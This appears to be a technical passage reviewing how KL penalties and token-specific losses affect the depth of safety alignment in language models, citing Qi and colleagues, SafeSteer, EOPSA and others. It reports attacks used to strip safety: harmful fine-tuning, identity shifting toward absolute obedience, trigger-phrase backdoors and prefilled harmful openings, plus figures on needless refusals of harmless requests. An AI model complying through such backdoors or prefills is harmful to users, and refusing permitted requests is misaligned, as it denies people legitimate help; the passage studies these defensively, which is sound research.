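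At the start of training, that distribution is the reference model's, so the penalty has no effect. The KL late in a supplied harmful answer can therefore be low because neither term acted on that text, rather than because the penalty kept it low.

A remark in Young's appendix supports this. The recovery term averages over supplied prefixes, while the KL term averages over prefixes the policy generates. The shift in the log-odds of recovery is therefore μγ^(t−1) multiplied by the ratio of how often training supplies a prefix to how often the policy produces it. If training supplies a harmful prefix 100 times as often as the policy produces it, a shift of 5 becomes 500. A penalty on the policy's own samples barely limits deeper training on such prefixes, provided that something else supplies them.

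The choice of estimator could matter indirectly by changing how often these visits occur. In the earlier calculation for *DeepSeekMath*'s settings, k3 in the loss held compliance at about 1%, whereas an unbiased reverse-KL penalty of the same strength would let it fall much further, leaving fewer chances to learn about the tokens that follow. A biased estimator might therefore keep a little more training on late harmful tokens, though this is speculative and the gradient at those tokens would still be small.

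### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same prompts and stop each run at the same refusal rate. The runs would vary two factors. The KL penalty would be either absent or at an ordinary strength, and the policy would either write every response from the beginning or continue from supplied harmful openings for a share of the batch. The researchers would then score each model on the same supplied harmful answers and on its own responses, recording the KL and the chance of returning to a refusal at each position.

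If the penalty causes shallow alignment, the runs without it should recover more often from harmful openings, even when the policy wrote all its own training responses. If the cause is that training never visits harmful continuations, supplying them as prefixes should deepen alignment with or without a penalty, provided the reward gives credit for turning back. If the reward depends only on a response's opening, the prefixes would provide no useful gradient, which would be evidence for Young's horizon. Young's remedy changes both the prefixes and the reward, so its success wouldn't show which change mattered.

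Recording gradient size at each position would test the other two accounts. Under Lyu and colleagues' mechanism, gradients should be small wherever the model is confident, regardless of position, while under Bach and colleagues' they should shrink with position even among tokens of equal confidence. Adding runs with k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, matched for overall KL, would show whether the estimator changes the depth of safety training.

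## Varying the penalty's strength from token to token

So far β has been the same at every token, so the penalty's strength at each token has depended on the estimator and its placement. Developers can also vary the strength directly, with a coefficient β_t that depends on the token. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety alignment was concentrated in the first few tokens, and they used such a coefficient to protect those tokens. They argued that if a model's refusals depend on how its response opens, limiting changes to the opening should protect the model when someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data.

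### A tighter constraint on the first five tokens

Their method changes the loss in supervised fine-tuning. The aligned model is both the starting point and the reference. For a training response y, the loss is

−Σ_t (2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log[π_θ(y_t | prefix) / π_aligned(y_t | prefix)] )

where σ is the logistic function. If Δ_t stands for log π_aligned − log π_θ at the training token, the gradient at that token is

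−2σ(β_t Δ_t) · ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix)

The constraint multiplies each token's ordinary fine-tuning gradient by a weight, 2σ(β_t Δ_t). The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models agree, and falls as the model learns the token. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 at the first token, 2 at tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 after that. The table gives the resulting weights.

| Fine-tuning has made the training token | Token 1 | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
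|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times as likely | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times as likely | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The weight is never negative, so the loss can slow the learning of a token but can't reverse it, whereas a KL penalty could. Qi and colleagues prove that in the limit of large β_t, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the aligned model. The proof assumes that any token in the vocabulary can follow each prefix in the training data. Real datasets usually contain only one continuation per prefix. In that case, for large β_t, every policy that gives the next token at least the probability the aligned model gave it has an equally low loss.

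An appendix derives the loss from a reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of β_t · KL(π_θ ‖ π_aligned) at each position:

1. The optimal policy π* multiplies the aligned model's probability for each token by exp(V/β_t) and rescales, where V is the value of continuing from that token. V is therefore β_t times the log-ratio of the two policies, plus a constant.
2. Qi and colleagues assume that the training token is better than what the aligned model would have written, with probability σ(V(y_t) − average V), where the average runs over the aligned model's own choices.
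3. Substituting the first result into the second cancels the constant and leaves σ(β_t · log[π*(y_t)/π_aligned(y_t)] + β_t · KL).
4. A KL is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. Maximizing the logarithm of that bound gives the loss, up to a constant factor.

The paper writes the KL in step 3 as KL(π* ‖ π_aligned), but it should be KL(π_aligned ‖ π*) because the average is over the aligned model's tokens. The bound holds in either direction. The prefixes come from the training data, so this penalty has no term for a token's effect on later divergence.

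Qi and colleagues tested the loss on Llama-2-7B-Chat against three attacks. The first fine-tunes the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second, identity shifting, trains it to describe itself as absolutely obedient. The third, a backdoor attack, trains it to comply when a trigger phrase appears. Qi and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K, a set of math problems, to see whether it could still learn a useful task. The first three rows show the rate of harmful answers.

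| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | β_t = 0.1 throughout | β_t = 0.5 throughout | β_t = 2 throughout | Tighter on first five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 41.7% | 39.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% | 37.4% |

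The position-dependent setting beat a uniform β_t of 0.5 on every row, which is good evidence that the opening of a response should be protected more than the rest. It still reduced Llama's improvement on GSM8K, where the model started at 25.5%, by about a quarter. Gemma's accuracy did not drop (63.6% with the constraint and 63.3% without), while its harmful answers after the first attack fell from 81.6% to 1.9%. The uniform β_t of 2 left Llama far below its starting accuracy, so it did more harm than preventing learning alone would have.

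Every weight starts at 1, so the first update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up accounts for more of the benefit than the main comparison suggests.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
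| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Dialogue summaries (harmless) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries (harmless) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The model needs the constraint when it is fine-tuned on harmful data. On harmless data, warm-up alone reduced harmful answers almost as much as the constraint did, and it left GSM8K accuracy at 41.6%. A company worried only about accidental damage might therefore do as well without the constraint. Qi and colleagues' explanation of that damage supports this. Aligned models are very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which these datasets lack, so the first updates are unusually large. On the dialogue summaries, harmful answers had already reached 22.1% after ten steps.

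### Loosening the penalty where the reference model is unsure

A penalty can also hold back tokens that need to change. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weakened it wherever the reference model was uncertain. Their rule is

β_t = β · J_t^n, with J_t = (H_max − H_t) / H_max

where H_t is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution and H_max is the largest entropy possible. J_t is 1 when the reference model is certain and 0 when it considers every token equally likely. (The paper calls the exponent β; n avoids confusion with the penalty's strength.)

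To test the rule, they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, with each step written out. They then used reinforcement learning on eight-digit numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model mostly failed at a few "critical tokens", where it had to copy an eighth digit but tended to end the number after seven. A mistake there always made the answer wrong. The reference model was also less certain at these tokens, with J_t about 0.13 lower than elsewhere.

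With n at 150, a small drop in J_t removes almost all of the penalty. A token with J_t of 0.999 keeps 86% of it, while one with J_t of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. The model trained this way was more accurate than one trained with the standard penalty. Its probability of choosing correctly at the critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting value. Vassoyan and colleagues estimated the KL with k2 and describe the penalty as part of the loss. That combination has the correct gradient at each prefix, so the weighting is a more likely cause of the difference than a biased estimator.

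The gain is less certain than the main learning curves suggest. In a sweep over nine random seeds, values of n from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, but the error margins were wide, and performance collapsed at 10,000. At that exponent, even a token with J_t of 0.999 keeps less than 0.01% of the penalty, so the collapse suggests that the penalty on confident tokens was useful. The paper also acknowledges that the task is far simpler than the ones language models usually face.

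Vassoyan and colleagues note that their rule doesn't deal with overconfidence, which would matter in safety training. In the comply/refuse example, the unaligned reference model complies 95% of the time. With GPT-2's usual vocabulary and n = 150, the opening would keep only 6% of the penalty, leaving training free to change it. If the reference model complied 99.9% of the time, the opening would keep 90%, so the rule would protect compliance most where the reference model gave it the highest probability.

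Later work on reasoning also applies the penalty mainly to low-entropy tokens, where the model is confident. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the KL weight on these tokens and scored 26.6 on a coding test with no penalty, 29.4 at a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 at 0.005. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets β_t to zero on all but the low-entropy tokens, with a separate value for the ones among them that contribute most to the fall in entropy. For supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) penalizes tokens with high entropy and high KL. It leaves them out of the main loss but still applies a KL penalty, because they drifted even when excluded from that loss. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) drops the penalty on redundant tokens, regardless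 of their entropy, once a response exceeds its length limit, so that training can suppress them.

### Limiting the loss to safety-related tokens

To preserve refusals, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose tokens by identity instead of position in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They had an aligned Qwen model refuse harmful requests, compared its token probabilities on those refusals with the base model's, and selected the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most. The list includes "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also "or" and a comma. Making these 50 tokens more likely in the base model reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting random tokens had almost no effect.

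During fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' loss applies a forward KL over the selected tokens at every position, with the aligned model as the reference. They had found that a KL over all tokens was either too weak to protect refusals or too strong to allow learning, much as Qi and colleagues found with a uniform β_t. With up to 10% harmful data, their method held attack success to between 5.75% and 9.27% on one benchmark and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The loss multiplies only the reference model's probabilities by safety weights, so it isn't zero even when the two models agree, and it pulls the policy towards the most heavily weighted tokens as well as keeping it close to the aligned model.

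Two other methods apply a KL loss to selected tokens to pull a model towards a safer teacher instead of holding it in place.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, made the teacher by adding a fixed "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations, which causes it to refuse even harmless requests. They collected its refusals of 160 harmless requests. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability the steering had multiplied most received one vote each, and the 50 tokens with the most votes formed the set S. The unsteered model then answered 100 harmful requests, and training minimized

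Σ_{v in S} π_θ(v | prefix) · log[π_θ(v | prefix) / π_teacher(v | prefix)]

averaged over positions. The table gives average attack success on seven safety tests and average scores on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9%, 0.9% | 71.7, 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6%, 1.5% | 68.9, 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3%, 4.1% | 63.6, 62.9 |
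| Llama-3-8B | 3.8%, 3.5% | 63.6, 63.2 |

All four models already refused most harmful requests, and Llama-3-8B barely changed. Limiting the loss to S did help preserve other skills. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead, the 3B Llama model's average on mathematics and coding fell from 44.9 to 41.1, though Qwen3-4B's average differed by only 0.4 points.

The sum over S alone isn't a true KL divergence. For a single selected token, the sum is lowest when the policy gives that token 1/e, or about 37%, of the teacher's probability. It lacks the correction that *EMA Policy Gradient* adds to its top-k sum. Rescaling both distributions to sum to one over S produces a true KL, but then nothing limits the total probability of those tokens. With rescaling, three of the four models became safer, and general ability fell by up to 4.8 points.

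Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, select positions instead of vocabulary entries. Their teacher is the same model with an instruction to refuse, as in the method of Fu and colleagues. At each position of the student's response, they compare the most probable token under the student with the most probable under the teacher. They keep the position if the teacher's token shifts the response from complying to refusing ("The" becomes "But"), starts a check for risk ("make" becomes "check") or names a harm ("illegal"). A language model compiles the lists of such words in advance. The loss is the forward KL, averaged over the kept positions.

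They also cap the length of the student's responses. The cap is the longest tested length at which the teacher can take over the student's text and still reach a safe answer at least 75% of the time. During one run, the cap rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens as the student became safer.

| Model | Measure | Before | KL at every token | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safe answers | 54.4% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
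| | Refusals of harmless requests | 0.2% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers | 71.4% | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| | Refusals of harmless requests | 1.2% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Safe answers | 45.2% | 75.6% | 96.1% |
| | Refusals of harmless requests | 1.4% | 5.4% | 14.6% |

On average, only four to seven tokens per response contributed to training, and reasoning scores stayed within about one point of their starting values. The 7B model's safety came with nearly three times as many needless refusals as when the KL penalty was applied at every token.

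It is harder to tell how much the choice of tokens mattered. On the smallest model, adding the filter raised safe answers from 86.1% to 91.2%. But the loss is divided by the number of kept positions, so cutting these from 473 to 7 also gave each one about 64 times as much weight. Part of the gain could come from this increase. Liu and colleagues also trained on one category of tokens at a time. Training only on positions where the teacher began checking for risk worked best, producing 89.3% safe answers from about one token in every two responses. Yet training only on punctuation and function words, which they class as irrelevant to safety, still raised safe answers from 54.4% to 75.6%. Either these positions carry some of the safety signal, or training on them changes shared weights that also affect other positions.

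### What the reference model does at the opening

A tight constraint on early tokens preserves whatever the reference model does there, as two opposite versions of the comply/refuse example show. In the first, an aligned reference model refuses 99% of the time and training rewards compliance with 1 point. In the second, an unaligned reference model refuses 5% of the time and training rewards refusal with 1 point. The table shows how often the optimal policy refuses under an exact reverse-KL penalty.

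| β at the opening | Aligned reference, reward for complying | Unaligned reference, reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 28.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.9% |

A β of 2 preserves refusals when the reference is the aligned model, even though the reward is higher for harmful answers. The same β with the unaligned model as the reference leaves a policy that still starts to comply with 92% of harmful requests. A developer who used Qi and colleagues' schedule in the original safety training would therefore protect the behaviour that the training was meant to remove.

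Such a schedule could also push safety training deeper into the response. Suppose 1% of the unaligned model's compliant answers turn back to a refusal at a later token. If β is 0.04 throughout, the optimal policy opens with compliance 16% of the time and then almost always turns back, as calculated earlier. Raising β to 2 only at the opening increases the 16% to about 95%. The policy would keep producing compliant openings during training, giving it many chances to learn to turn back. It would also begin most of its refusals by agreeing to help, which few developers would want. The calculation includes only two decisions, and training might not find the optimum.

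A reference model with shallow alignment creates a different problem. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful training text can lower the reference model's confidence in refusal tokens, which weakens the signal it provides later in the answer. They compensate by mixing in predictions that the reference model makes without the user's request in its input. Qi and colleagues' constraint has no such correction. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and keeping a fine-tuned model close to it does not reduce that rate.

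### Adding recoveries to the training data

Qi and colleagues addressed this weakness by changing the training data. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained the model to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, since bomb instructions might break off into "I cannot fulfill your request", and both human writers and the model itself would be unlikely to produce it. To preserve the model's other abilities, they mixed in harmless requests paired with the original model's answers.

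| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer counted | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The tests with supplied openings measure recovery directly, unlike a KL curve. But the longest supplied opening was 40 tokens, and training covered openings of up to 100, so the results don't show whether the model would also recover after several hundred.

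Recovery training gave limited protection against further fine-tuning. The 100 harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Adding the constraint with warm-up lowered this to 5.2%, about the same as the constraint alone. Compared with the constraint alone, the combination did better against identity shifting (3.0% vs. 8.1%) and slightly worse against the backdoor (12.7% vs. 10.9%). The two methods seem to protect against mostly different attacks, because recovery examples teach the model to recover from a bad opening, while the constraint makes it harder for fine-tuning to produce one.

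### When the important tokens come later

Protecting a fixed set of positions can miss the point where the model decides whether to help. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before deciding, and its first five may be a stock phrase. Some harm also has no single point of decision. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes pages of useful code and then adds one offensive comment. Sel and colleagues trained models to mark a harmful passage wherever it occurs, go back and replace it. When an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, harmful continuations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 61.0% to 5.7%. They also tied a fine-tuning constraint to their special backtracking tokens and report that this worked better than constraining the initial tokens.

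Choosing tokens automatically avoids relying on fixed positions but can fail badly. When Li and colleagues selected the token set S from the responses of an unsteered Llama-3-8B instead of the steered teacher, it filled with line breaks. After training, attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%. They attribute the failure to the model's shallow alignment, which left it without a consistent refusal signal beyond the first few tokens. Selection rules that compare an aligned model with a base model could have the same weakness.

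How much utility the model loses also depends on the task. If the correct answer is one or two tokens long, a constraint on the first five tokens covers all of it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that DeepAlign, a defence that constrains output probabilities, reduced the average harmfulness score after an attack from 70.7 to 23.7 but lowered accuracy on two classification tasks with very short answers. The paper suggests that the constraint left the model too little room to learn these tasks.

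All the defences against harmful fine-tuning also work only if whoever runs the training uses them. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can impose a position-dependent loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.
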